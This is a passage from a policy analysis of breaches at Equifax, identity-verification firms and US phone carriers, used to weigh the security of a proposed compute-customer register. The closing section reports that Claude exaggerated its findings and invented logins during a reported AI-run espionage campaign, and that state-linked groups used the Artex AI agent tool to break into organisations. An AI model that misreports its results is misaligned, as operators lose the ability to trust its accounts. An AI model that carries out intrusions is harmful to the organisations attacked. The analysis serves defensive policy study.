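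Official reports disagree on how long the certificate had been expired. GAO says about 10 months before the breach, and the FTC also gives 10 months. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises the report that the committee's Republicans released after a 14-month investigation, gives 19 months. Different starting points don't explain the whole gap, since 10 months before the theft began was July 2016 and 19 months before its discovery was the end of 2015. On either count, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic at any point during the theft. The House staff also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, so the lapse was part of a wider pattern.

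The counts of victims differ less. Equifax first announced 143 million people, and the House Oversight Committee gives a final figure of 148 million. GAO counts at least 145.5 million in the United States and nearly 1 million elsewhere. The FTC uses about 147 million. By its breakdown, the intruders took at least 147 million names and birth dates, 145.5 million Social Security numbers, and 209,000 payment card numbers. The difference between the first two figures may be one reason the counts of victims disagree.

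GAO relied on interviews and on documents from Equifax and its security consultant rather than testing the company's security itself, so its account, though unflattering, is largely Equifax's own. The House staff went further and called the breach "entirely preventable". They argued that Equifax began aggressively expanding its data collection in 2005 without an adequate plan to protect the data. According to Carrier Management (2018), Equifax replied that the staff's report had "significant inaccuracies" and that the company had not had enough time to review it, although it supported many of the recommendations.

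The claim that the breach was preventable is easier to accept for Equifax than for OPM, because the company knew of the flaw and had ordered the repair two months before the theft. Calling it "entirely" preventable still seems too strong. A patient attacker who found the website patched might have tried something else, and the stored passwords would still have been there.

Equifax's data was divided among dozens of databases, but this gave little protection because one set of stored credentials opened so many of them. An intermediary that kept identities, workload details and verdicts in three databases would likewise gain little if the same administrator or forgotten file held the logins to all three.

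GAO also reports that Equifax put no limit on how often anyone could query its databases. Averaged over the 9,000 queries, the theft yielded

147,000,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 16,000 people per query.

An intermediary could make its system return one customer at a time and block anyone who looked up more than 20 in a day. Under that limit, the Equifax thieves would have needed about 20,000 years to copy the records they stole. But a thief could read a register of 500 compute customers in 25 days, and could get the ten most interesting ones on the first day. Because a query limit protects a small database much less than a big one, an intermediary would also need somebody to ask why each file was opened.

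### Four Chinese officers

In February 2020 a federal grand jury in Atlanta indicted four members of China's People's Liberation Army for the theft: Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei. The Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* places them in the army's 54th Research Institute and lists nine counts, which cover computer fraud, economic espionage, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit each.

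The indictment alleges that the four defendants routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day. According to GAO, Equifax was still able to use undamaged logs to work out which commands the intruders had run and what they had taken. OPM's investigators lacked the logs to do the same.

The economic-espionage charges treat Equifax's data compilations and database designs as trade secrets, which helps explain why there was an indictment at all. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr said that the United States does not normally charge foreign soldiers or intelligence officers for what they do abroad. One exception he gave was hacking to steal intellectual property for another country's private sector. He argued that the indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data was just as unacceptable. By contrast,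 intelligence officials in 2015 had called the OPM files a fair target.

A compute register would hold both ordinary espionage targets, such as a government's verdicts on suspected front companies, and information closer to trade secrets, such as a developer's training schedule. Prosecutors could probably charge someone for stealing the schedule, but the threat of an American trial does little to deter an officer who stays in China.

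No court has tested the allegations, and all four accused are presumed innocent. China denied the allegations, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, said that the country firmly opposed cyberattacks of any kind and was also a victim of them, according to the Associated Press' *China Denies Cybertheft Following Equifax Accusations* (2020). He also accused the United States of large-scale cyberspying on foreign governments, companies and individuals. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, led its report, *China refutes US accusation of cyber theft* (2020), with a narrower denial, that the government and military had never engaged in the cyber theft of trade secrets.

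### No sign of a sale

Criminals who steal Social Security numbers usually try to sell or use them fairly quickly. In February 2019, a year before the indictment, CNBC interviewed eight experts, including people who search criminal markets for stolen data and intelligence officials who had worked on the investigation. According to Gizmodo Australia's account, none of them had seen any sign of the Equifax data on those markets. The Block's *Equifax's stolen data has not been used for quick monetary gains* explains the specialists' reasoning that thieves might have waited for the publicity to die down, but anyone who wanted money should have sold the data by then because personal data loses value to criminals with age.

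In November 2024, as the last settlement payments went out, Equifax still said there was no evidence that anyone had sold or used the data (Equifax, 2024). The company has an interest in saying so. It is also hard to prove that a particular fraud began with a particular breach, because criminals can get the same person's number from several places.

The lack of any known sale of the data is consistent with theft by a state, but it is weak evidence by itself, since a criminal could have sold the data privately or been too frightened to sell it. It is even weaker evidence that the theft did no harm. The Associated Press reported that, as of February 2020, the FBI had not seen anyone use the data to target or blackmail people, though officials did not rule out that it could happen later. A foreign service that used the files well would try to hide this from the FBI.

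### Anthem, Marriott and the value of joining files

Barr presented the Equifax breach as one of a series that he attributed to China, including the thefts from OPM and the health insurer Anthem and the intrusion into Marriott hotels. He said such data could be used to develop AI tools and create "intelligence targeting packages". Anthem disclosed in February 2015 that intruders had reached records on nearly 79 million people, including Social Security numbers and employment details. Marriott disclosed in November 2018 that intruders had been in the reservation system of its Starwood hotels since 2014. They had access to hundreds of millions of guest records, including more than five million unencrypted passport numbers.

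Barr's attribution is an official accusation and doesn't prove that one organisation took all four collections or combined them. If one organisation did both, the combined records would be much more useful than the separate collections. A complete credit file shows who is in debt, a clearance file shows who may have access to secrets, and a hotel's records show who travelled where.

Suppose a foreign service has complete sets of all three and is looking for Americans to recruit. It starts with about 20 million people who have applied for background checks, far too many to approach. If one in 20 has serious debts, the credit files reduce the list to 1 million. If one in 1,000 of those has recently stayed in a city where the service can work freely, the hotel records reduce it to

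20,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 people.

The fractions are invented, but combining records does narrow a list in this way. A small team could read 1,000 files by hand. None of the three collections would have produced that list alone. The last and largest reduction came from the hotel chain's records, though the chain might never have thought it held anything secret.

To join the files, the service needs something that appears in more than one of them. Credit and clearance files share a Social Security number, which makes the match almost exact. Hotels don't ask for one, so an analyst would have to match a guest's name with a birth date, passport number or home address. This is where the Equifax theft may have been most useful. The FTC's list of what the intruders took consists mainly of names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers, and it is not clear that they got full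 borrowing histories for more than a fraction of the victims. Even without anyone's debts, a table of those four items for 147 million people would help to connect almost any other two collections about Americans. (The clearance files already contained some financial information of their own.)

### A developer's workload and its staff's debts

The same method would work with a compute register. Suppose the register shows that a start-up went from renting 2,000 chips to 20,000 in a month, all at one data center, and lists contact details for the three people who administer the account. The foreign intelligence service looks them up in the personal data it already has and finds that one of them is behind on a mortgage and flies to the same foreign city every spring. It now has someone to approach, a way to tempt them, and good reason to hurry, because a large training run has apparently just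 begun.

Without the register, the service could still find most of the start-up's engineers on a professional networking site, but it would not know which few of them controlled the machines or that this was the month to try. The other records would supply personal details, many of which a thief could have collected years earlier. Birth dates and Social Security numbers stolen in 2017 are still accurate in 2026, so a spy who already has the old records needs only one new theft to make them useful again.

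The harm from a breach at the intermediary would depend partly on thefts from hotels, insurers and credit bureaus, which it can't control, but it can limit the data it collects itself. It does not need an administrator's personal telephone number if the company provides an office one, and a shared company mailbox would be better than a named person's address. The login records that the 2024 proposal asked for are harder to do without. They could reveal that a customer that claims to be Singaporean always connects from Beijing, which a vetting body would want to know, but an attacker could also learn from them where and when the administrators work. The cloud provider could keep these records and answer the intermediary's questions about a particular customer, so that they are not stored centrally.

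Leaving everything with the cloud provider would not prevent linkage either. A thief who broke into this start-up's provider could join the same records, though only for that provider's customers.

### What Equifax paid and changed

Equifax reached a settlement in July 2019 with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and 50 US states and territories. The company agreed to pay at least $575 million:

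- $300 million to a fund for credit monitoring and for consumers' losses;
- $175 million to 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico;
- $100 million in civil penalties to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Equifax would add up to $125 million to the fund if the first payment was not enough, bringing the maximum to $700 million. It had already set aside $690 million for losses in its first-quarter accounts, according to a company filing. Divided among 147 million people, even the maximum comes to less than $5 each. The fund paid out about $70 million in cash, which covered losses, time spent, and payments to people who chose money over credit monitoring.

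The settlement also set security requirements for Equifax. The company had to put a named employee in charge of security, assess its risks every year, test its safeguards, and make sure that suppliers with access to its data had safeguards too. Its board had to certify compliance every year. Every two years, an outside assessor, subject to FTC approval, had to examine the security programme and cite the evidence for its conclusions.

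Equifax officials told GAO in 2018 that they were introducing a new process for finding and fixing software flaws, monitoring the network continuously and separating systems that had no need to communicate. GAO did not check how well these changes worked. By 2024, Equifax said it had spent more than $1.5 billion on security and new technology, more than twice the maximum amount of its settlement.

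### Does paying afterwards make anyone careful?

The $1.5 billion that Equifax spent over seven years, more than $200 million a year, is the best evidence that the breach made it more careful. A board that considered only the likely fine would have spent far less. If a company thinks it has a 2 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $700 million, its expected loss is $14 million a year, and halving the risk is worth only $7 million a year. Before 2017, a board might have thought even 2 percent much too high. Equifax would have spent some of the money on new computers anyway, and it presumably also feared lost contracts, further lawsuits and more angry hearings.

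A year after Equifax announced the breach, no federal agency had taken any enforcement action, CBS News reported, although regulators in eight states had reached an agreement with the company that required better security without an admission of wrongdoing. In December 2018, the Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Science Committees complained that a bipartisan investigation had confirmed earlier findings about the breach but disregarded the reforms that Democrats wanted. They produced their own report, *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018).

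Part of the problem was that no agency had clear authority to inspect Equifax for compliance with the main federal rule on securing financial data. GAO explains that the FTC enforced the rule but could not routinely examine credit bureaus, so it typically had to wait for an incident. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could examine the larger bureaus but had no authority over the rule. Equifax accepted outside assessments in 2019. If they had been in place in 2016, one of them might have found the company's few hundred expired certificates. A law creating a compute intermediary could require such assessments from the start.

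Fines would work even less well on the intermediary than on Equifax, which could pay $575 million and stay in business. A body that vetted a few hundred customers would probably be small, and a penalty on that scale would bankrupt it, just as losing OPM's work bankrupted the contractor USIS. If the body were a government office, taxpayers would pay the fine.

Victims of a breach at the intermediary would also struggle to prove their losses. The Equifax fund reimbursed people for money and time they had spent because of the breach, which makes sense when the danger is a thief opening a credit card in somebody's name. If a foreign intelligence service used the intermediary's files to recruit an engineer and copy a model, the developer might not learn of it for years, or might never connect it with the intermediary. Insurance or a bond posted in advance would provide some money to pay claims,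 but the developer would still have to know that it had a claim.

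## Breaches at companies that check identities for others

Some private companies already do for their clients roughly what the intermediary would do for cloud providers. A bar, a car-rental desk or a crypto exchange sends them a customer's identity document, and they reply whether it looks genuine. Each company serves many clients, so it can collect far more documents than any one client has. Since 2024, intruders have breached at least two such companies, IDScan and Sumsub. In 2025, thieves also obtained identity documents that customers had given to the crypto exchange Coinbase and the chat platform Discord, both times through outside support contractors.

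### 153 million licences for sale

IDScan is a Louisiana company whose clients scan driver's licences at the counter and upload the scans to its cloud. On 31 August 2026 a source told the journalist Brian Krebs about Nexus, a new dark-web site that was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian licences and offering Krebs's own as a free sample.

Brian Krebs traced the scans by asking more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licences (Krebs on Security, 2026). He found nine and compared the times stamped on the images with the owners' travels. Several of them had rented cars from Hertz, which IDScan listed as a client. His and his mother's scans were a few seconds apart because they had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk together.

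IDScan says it learned of the theft around 1 September, the day Krebs published. According to its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the intruder had access to its VeriScan platform for about five months, from 4 April to 2 September. The seller claimed to have been copying data for over a year. Krebs's scan dated from June 2025, but that doesn't show which account is right, because IDScan kept old scans and an intruder who first gained access in April 2026 could have copied it from storage.

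The company has not said how the intruder got in, but it told the Illinois attorney general that it had since restricted or shut down some of its APIs, "including for client accounts". APIs are the connections through which other companies' software requests data. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, takes the API changes as a possible clue to how the intruder got in. If the thieves used a client's connection to reach other clients' scans, a compute intermediary would have even more reason to limit what each cloud provider's login can fetch.

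In the same filing, IDScan put the number of people affected at 13 to 15 million, less than a tenth of the number of licences on Nexus. Bars and dispensaries scan regular customers many times, which might explain part of the gap. But IDScan did not say how it reached its estimate, and it had not seen the full collection because the seller wanted payment.

The number of licences on Nexus grew by nearly 400,000 in one day. IDScan performs about 21 million checks a month, or 700,000 a day, so the thieves may have been adding more than half of the scans as they came in. If they had kept this up for the five months that IDScan admits to, they would have collected

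400,000 × 150 = 60 million licences.

One day's growth is a poor guide to growth over five months, but on these figures the other 90 million or so came either from scans IDScan already had in storage or from an intrusion that lasted longer than the company has found.

It is too early to know what the breach will cost. IDScan is paying for credit monitoring, and by 7 September it faced four proposed class actions (Abdullahi, 2026, *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*). When it posted its notice, it instructed search engines not to list the page (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). Three weeks later the notice still said the company knew of no misuse of the data, although someone had been selling it.

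### Why the scans were still there

IDScan stored scans of visitors' licences by default, though a scan has little further use once a clerk knows that the licence is genuine and its holder is old enough to come in. IDScan's help page, *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*, says that new accounts start with "Collect all" and keep every record, and that the data can be valuable for marketing. A client that never changed this setting would therefore have kept the scans indefinitely.

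*Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reports that clients on the cheapest plan could not change how long IDScan kept scans. The company may have since changed its policy, because its help page now offers automatic deletion on every plan, after between eight hours and a year. Some clients may not have known IDScan was keeping any data. Caesars Entertainment said it had stopped using VeriScan in February 2025 and had not authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts.

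IDScan's software makes an exception for US military identity cards, deleting their images by default because federal law restricts copying them, though clients can turn this setting off. This suggests a legal duty can change a default fairly easily, but few laws impose one. Illinois requires cannabis dispensaries to scan every customer's identity document but sets no date for deleting the image, according to Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst whom Krebs interviewed. Keefner's firm, The Industry Group, found that ten of 26 vendors of scanning products published nothing about how long they kept images. He blames the industry's habit of archiving the scan as a record when the client only needed a yes or no.

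Companies sometimes have better reasons for keeping documents. Some Discord users appealed decisions about their age by sending photos of their identity documents, which somebody had to look at. ID.me, which verifies people's identities for US government agencies, says it follows the National Archives' seven-year minimum for keeping records. An intermediary that belonged to the government or worked for it might face a similar rule that stopped it from deleting files as soon as it had finished with them.

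### Support agents who took bribes

Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, has to identify its customers much as a bank does. Criminals obtained customers' records by bribing overseas support agents who already had access to them. The copying began on 26 December 2024 and Coinbase discovered it four and a half months later, on 11 May 2025, according to state filings summarised in ClaimDepot's *Coinbase Data Breach Affects 69,461 Users in the United States* (2025). The stolen records included names, addresses, birth dates and government identity documents. The thieves used these records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency.

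Some of the agents worked for a subcontractor, TaskUs. Weiss and Roberts (2025), writing in Fortune, describe the agents as low-paid and open to bribes, and report that TaskUs had caught two of them early in 2025, months before Coinbase's official date of discovery. Criminals had also targeted other support companies that worked for Coinbase. An employer that catches one bribed agent may reasonably think it has found a single dishonest employee, because recognising a campaign requires seeing cases from several contractors.

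The thieves demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction, according to its *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). In December 2025, its chief executive said police in India had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

Coinbase (2026) reported in its annual filing that it had paid out $311.2 million in 2025 in reimbursements to customers and direct legal costs. That comes to

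311,200,000 ÷ 69,461 ≈ $4,500 per person,

compared with less than $5 each under the Equifax settlement. Coinbase's customers had lost sums of money that anyone could count, and the company chose to repay them. Losses to espionage are much harder to count, so Coinbase's bill is a poor guide to what a compute intermediary would have to pay.

### In through the help desk

Discord announced its breach on 3 October 2025. It said that the attackers had not broken into Discord itself but had reached data held by an outside customer-service provider, which it later named as 5CA, according to Fortune (2026). The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The attackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told The Record that the attackers' numbers were wrong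 and part of an extortion attempt, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. As with IDScan, outsiders can't check either count, and both sides had reasons to distort it.

Sumsub is a closer match for the proposed intermediary, since it performs KYC checks for other companies. In July 2024 somebody sent it a malicious attachment through its third-party support ticketing platform and gained access to an internal system that its support staff used. Sumsub found the intrusion only 18 months later, in a January 2026 security review. The *Security Notice* from Ndax, a crypto exchange that uses Sumsub, dates the detection to 22 January and says that Sumsub told its clients on 2 February.

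The intruder seems to have got very little. According to Sumsub's *Security Incident Update* (2026), the exposed data was mostly names, with some email addresses and telephone numbers, and the intruder did not reach identity documents or the systems that perform the checks. Sumsub has not published the number of people affected or the cost. Its account is the only detailed one, and after 18 months a company may no longer have the logs to rule out wider access. But if the account is right, keeping support staff's systems separate from the documents prevented a much worse breach.

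Sumsub also says it undergoes regular independent audits, and it lists several well-known security certifications. If the audits and certifications were in place throughout those 18 months, the auditors missed the intrusion too, so an intermediary could not rely on outside assessments like Equifax's to find a quiet intruder.

### What a small body could avoid

A body with a few hundred customers should be able to avoid most of the problems with subcontractors. Coinbase and Discord hired outside companies because they have millions of users to support, but this body's own staff could answer its customers' questions. It would still have to buy software, and Sumsub's intruder got in through another company's ticketing platform. It might also need local investigators to trace owners abroad, much as OPM relied on USIS and KeyPoint. The body could send them a company name and a question without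 giving them access to its files.

Bribery is harder to deal with. Ten well-paid analysts are easier to vet and supervise than a thousand agents in overseas call centres. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance per year of taking a bribe, which is an invented figure. Among 1,000 people, somebody almost certainly would. Among ten, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 percent.

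But bribing a single analyst at the intermediary could expose the whole compute register, whereas the bribed Coinbase agents gave away the records of only a small part of its customers. A foreign intelligence service could also outbid a criminal gang or threaten an analyst's relatives, so 1 percent may be too low.

The intermediary could give each analyst 50 of its 500 customers, so that bribing one analyst would expose only a tenth of the register. However, an analyst with 50 files would often miss a company that had split its business between several providers, which would defeat the purpose of pooling the records. Software could compare owners across all the files and show analysts only the matches. Whoever maintained the software could probably still see everything, but that might be two people instead of ten.

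Keeping documents too long is the easiest of these weaknesses for a new body to fix, provided the law allows it. The intermediary could delete passport scans once it had checked them, and it would have no marketing reason to keep them. But this would mostly protect against criminals. A spy would rather have the verdicts and the ownership records, which the intermediary has to keep current to do its job, unless it adopts a design that avoids holding names. It has more choice about how much workload detail to keep. A running total would be enough to tell whether a customer had crossed a threshold, so the intermediary could delete the daily entries behind it.

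### Thieves who want to be paid

The thieves made themselves known in three of these four cases. Nexus advertised on a Russian crime forum, and the people who stole from Coinbase and Discord's contractor tried extortion. A foreign intelligence service would have done neither. IDScan apparently noticed nothing until outsiders told it, so a spy with the same access who offered nothing for sale might still be inside. The Sumsub intruder, who as far as is publicly known never asked for money, went unnoticed for more than three times as long as the five months at IDScan. Cases like these come to light largely because criminals seek buyers or ransoms, and there is no way to tell from them how many quieter thefts there have been.

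Stolen data can also pass from criminals to states. Nexus was open to paying customers, and its stock included scans of the licences of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and an assistant director of the FBI. In November, six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other verification companies about their security, warning that foreign adversaries could learn about Americans' behaviour from commercial data linked to government credentials (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). A foreign intelligence service that wanted to link such data to licences could have bought the scans from Nexus. Criminals might likewise steal a compute register if they thought a government would pay for it.

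These cases don't give a rate of breaches, because nobody seems to have counted the comparable companies that have never had one. Even the list of known breaches is uncertain. In November 2025 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an open database of about a billion identity records from 26 countries. They thought it belonged to IDMerit, another verification company (Bîzgă, 2026, *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records*). According to Biometric Update, IDMerit said it had found no compromise of customer data and suggested the report was an extortion attempt. The database may well have been connected to IDMerit, but the company disputes the report and nobody is known to have stolen the data, so this case can't safely be counted with the others.

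## A spying campaign against many phone companies at once

The breaches at OPM, Equifax and IDScan all exposed a large central store. Wiretap orders in the US are spread across many phone companies, so they allow a partial test of whether dispersed data is safer. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires these companies to build their networks so that they can carry out legal wiretaps. Each company handles the orders for its own customers, and none has the whole list. A Chinese state hacking group known as Salt Typhoon still got into the wiretap systems of several companies, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025).

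### From a few carriers to 80 countries

The first news reports appeared in early October 2024. On 25 October the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, said they were investigating, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. By December the White House had counted eight affected American telecoms companies, and an official told reporters that a "low, couple dozen" countries were affected (Fortune, 2024). The Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries* reports that by August 2025 the FBI had counted nine American telecoms companies, at least 200 American organisations of all kinds, and 80 countries. The telecoms companies included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

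The FBI also told at least 600 organisations that the group had shown an interest in their systems, though some of them may have lost nothing.

Officials have also revised the campaign's start to an earlier date. In December 2024 the White House thought it had begun at least a year or two earlier. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory signed by agencies from 13 countries, dates the activity to 2021 or earlier. Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, said the campaign began in 2019. These dates may not refer to exactly the same hackers, because the advisory covers a group that only partly overlaps with the one security companies call Salt Typhoon. Even if the latest of these dates is right, the hackers had been at work for about ten months before the public heard of them.

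The advisory links the campaign to three Chinese companies that sell services to the army and the Ministry of State Security. Leatherman said these companies could choose their own targets, which he thought explained the very large number of victims. If so, a small holder of data can't count on being overlooked. The advisory adds that the hackers may break into equipment whose owner doesn't interest them to reach someone who does.

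The US government sanctioned a Chinese company and an individual in January 2025 for their alleged part in the hacks. Beijing denies such accusations (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

Removing the hackers has been slow. In 2025 Leatherman described them as "largely contained" and dormant in the phone networks, according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. Later that year he warned that they had left hidden ways back in, and that a network secure six months earlier might not be secure now. Marc Rogers, a telecoms security expert, told Defense One that some networks had been struggling to get the intruders out for a year or more. OPM had to clean up its own network and one at the Interior Department, but in the phone campaign each carrier had to clean up separately, and one that did it badly could put other carriers at risk again.

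### What the hackers took

US agencies said in November 2024 that the hackers had obtained customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, according to Security Management's *U.S. Officials Offer Warnings and Guidance in the Wake of Salt Typhoon*. Call records show who called whom and when, but not what they said. The hackers targeted the phone conversations of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office, and of people associated with Kamala Harris's campaign.

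They also took some of the orders that police and intelligence agencies send to carriers. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* noted only that press reports suggested an attack on the wiretap systems. In August, Leatherman said the hackers had extracted call records and some law-enforcement directives, and had used them to work out who was calling whom and whom the United States suspected of spying.

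Between January and March 2024 the hackers also copied configuration files belonging to other government and infrastructure bodies, including at least two state government agencies. These files describe how a network's equipment is set up, so they may have been useful for later attacks. The intruders at OPM had also started by taking the manuals.

### Why a spy wants the wiretap list

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has eight agents in the United States and steals a list of tapped phone numbers. Most of the numbers will belong to suspected drug dealers and other criminals, but the service only needs to look up its own eight agents. If three are on the list, American investigators have noticed those three. The service can bring them home, or leave them in place and have them say misleading things on the phone. It can also keep using the other five with more confidence. The Congressional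 Research Service, as quoted by Alston & Bird, wrote in October 2024 that Salt Typhoon appeared to have conducted counterintelligence operations.

An intermediary's verdicts would likewise show a spy service which of its front companies had come under suspicion. They would probably reveal more than a carrier's wiretap records, because the intermediary would have its reasons on file, whereas a carrier normally doesn't need to know why it is tapping a line.

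Dispersal does limit what a thief can learn from any one list. If four of the eight agents use one carrier, three use a second and the last uses a third, the service has to break into all three carriers to check everybody, but it can check seven agents by breaking into the first two. A few big carriers serve most American phone users, so the data is much less dispersed than the number of carriers suggests.

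Dispersed verdicts would be safer in one respect than dispersed wiretap orders. A wiretap order records a government decision, so a spy who finds one at a single carrier learns that an agent is under suspicion. If cloud providers vetted customers separately, a verdict stolen from one of them would record only that company's opinion, and another provider or the government might disagree. If every provider relied on an intermediary's verdict, that verdict would be about as useful to a spy as a wiretap order.

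### How so many carriers fell together

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several systems meant to back each other up. A hospital with two emergency generators in the same basement can lose both to one flood. Similarly, a shared flaw or a single spying campaign can expose data held by many organizations at once, even though each has its own security.

The carriers use similar equipment, much of it from the same few manufacturers, so a flaw in one product could exist in many networks. According to the advisory, the hackers had considerable success with flaws that were already public, and investigators had not seen them use any previously unknown ones. Some of these flaws dated from 2018. The manufacturers had issued fixes, but many telecoms companies never installed them. The hackers often attacked large numbers of vulnerable devices at once.

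Phone companies also have to trust each other's networks to some extent, because calls and internet traffic pass between them. The advisory reports that the hackers used these links, including private connections between providers, to move from one network into another. This problem is separate from the shared flaws, since two carriers with the same unrepaired router can fall to the same attack without being connected. When carriers are connected, hackers may reach one that has secured its own equipment through one that hasn't.

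The wiretap law also contributed, because it gave every carrier something a foreign intelligence service would want. A rule requiring every cloud provider to keep the same ownership files would have the same effect.

This account of the causes is incomplete. The agencies that signed the advisory still called the hackers' first points of entry a critical information gap, and asked victims to report more. The public record doesn't show how many of the nine American companies were breached through a shared flaw, how many through another company's network, and how many through their own mistakes.

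The government had some warning of the hacks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) says that a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks in June 2022, and that the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is possible, but former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report only for early reconnaissance and did not get into American networks through it. A rule requiring carriers to install security fixes on time would have addressed the problem more directly. It would have had to cover every carrier, whereas a single intermediary would only need to keep its own systems up to date.

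A bipartisan House investigation found a possible further link in August 2026. Three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network connections in the United States after the government tried to push them out (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). That is fairly weak evidence that the carrier helped, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks. Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run Global Times said the accusations had no factual basis (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*).

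### T-Mobile cuts a cable

Early accounts listed T-Mobile with AT&T and Verizon among the affected networks, but T-Mobile found the intruders early and largely avoided a wide breach, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Its security chief, Jeff Simon, had been looking for suspicious activity for months. He and three colleagues then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised machine's cable.

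T-Mobile's experience is the best argument for dispersal in this case. As far as is publicly known, no single break-in opened every carrier's network. The hackers had to enter each network, through a shared flaw or a connected network, then find the wiretap system and stay hidden. A carrier with alert staff could stop them at any of these stages and protect its own customers' data, even if they succeeded at AT&T. If all the carriers' wiretap orders had been stored in one place, T-Mobile's customers would have depended on the security team there.

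With more holders, more people might also notice an intruder and warn the others, but this works only if they do it quickly. The 2025 advisory, with its long list of signs to look for, came out ten months after the first news reports.

### The FBI has a list as well

The law spreads wiretap systems across the carriers, but the FBI keeps records of its own surveillance. On 17 February 2026 it began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal information about people under investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes the hackers as linked to China.

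A thief with full access to such a system could learn about the FBI's cases without breaking into a phone company. The carriers' lists would still be worth stealing, since state and local police also send orders to carriers. But between 2024 and 2026, intruders reached wiretap information both at individual carriers and at a central office, so neither dispersing the information nor centralizing it kept it safe from a determined state.

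A vetting scheme without an intermediary could easily end up the same way. Cloud providers might keep separate files but still report every refusal to the Commerce Department, which would then have a central list of them. Regulators would have to either go without that list or protect it as carefully as they would expect an intermediary to.

### Thirty targets and one AI model

Spreading data across many companies protects it partly because each attack takes work. If a skilled team needs a month to break into one company, it needs two and a half years to break into thirty, so it will probably attack only the most promising few. AI is weakening this protection by reducing the work each attack takes.

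In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said that a group of hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic was confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

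Several security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account, and it had a commercial interest in its model seeming powerful. The company also corrected its announcement, which had greatly overstated how fast the model sent requests. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented logins that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

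Events in 2026 have made the general claim much more plausible. That summer a Chinese engineer released Artex, an AI tool for testing an organisation's defences, and hackers adapted it for real attacks, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool: Report* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a group with ties to China had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including telecoms providers in several regions. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon among Artex's users.

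Microsoft has also described a campaign in which another group, Storm-0940, used Artex AI agents. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese government. Storm-0940 tried to break into hundreds of organisations. Most attempts failed, but it gained lasting, high-level access to many victims' cloud systems, in several cases starting within three hours of first targeting them (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

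Anthropic's estimate gives a rough idea of how much cheaper such attacks could become. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can handle

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 to 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times as many targets.

A team that once had time for four cloud providers could then try 20 to 40, which might be all that are worth attacking. This probably overstates what the hackers could do, because the work left to people may be the slowest part, and not every attempt would succeed. Even so, spies would have less reason to leave the smaller providers alone.

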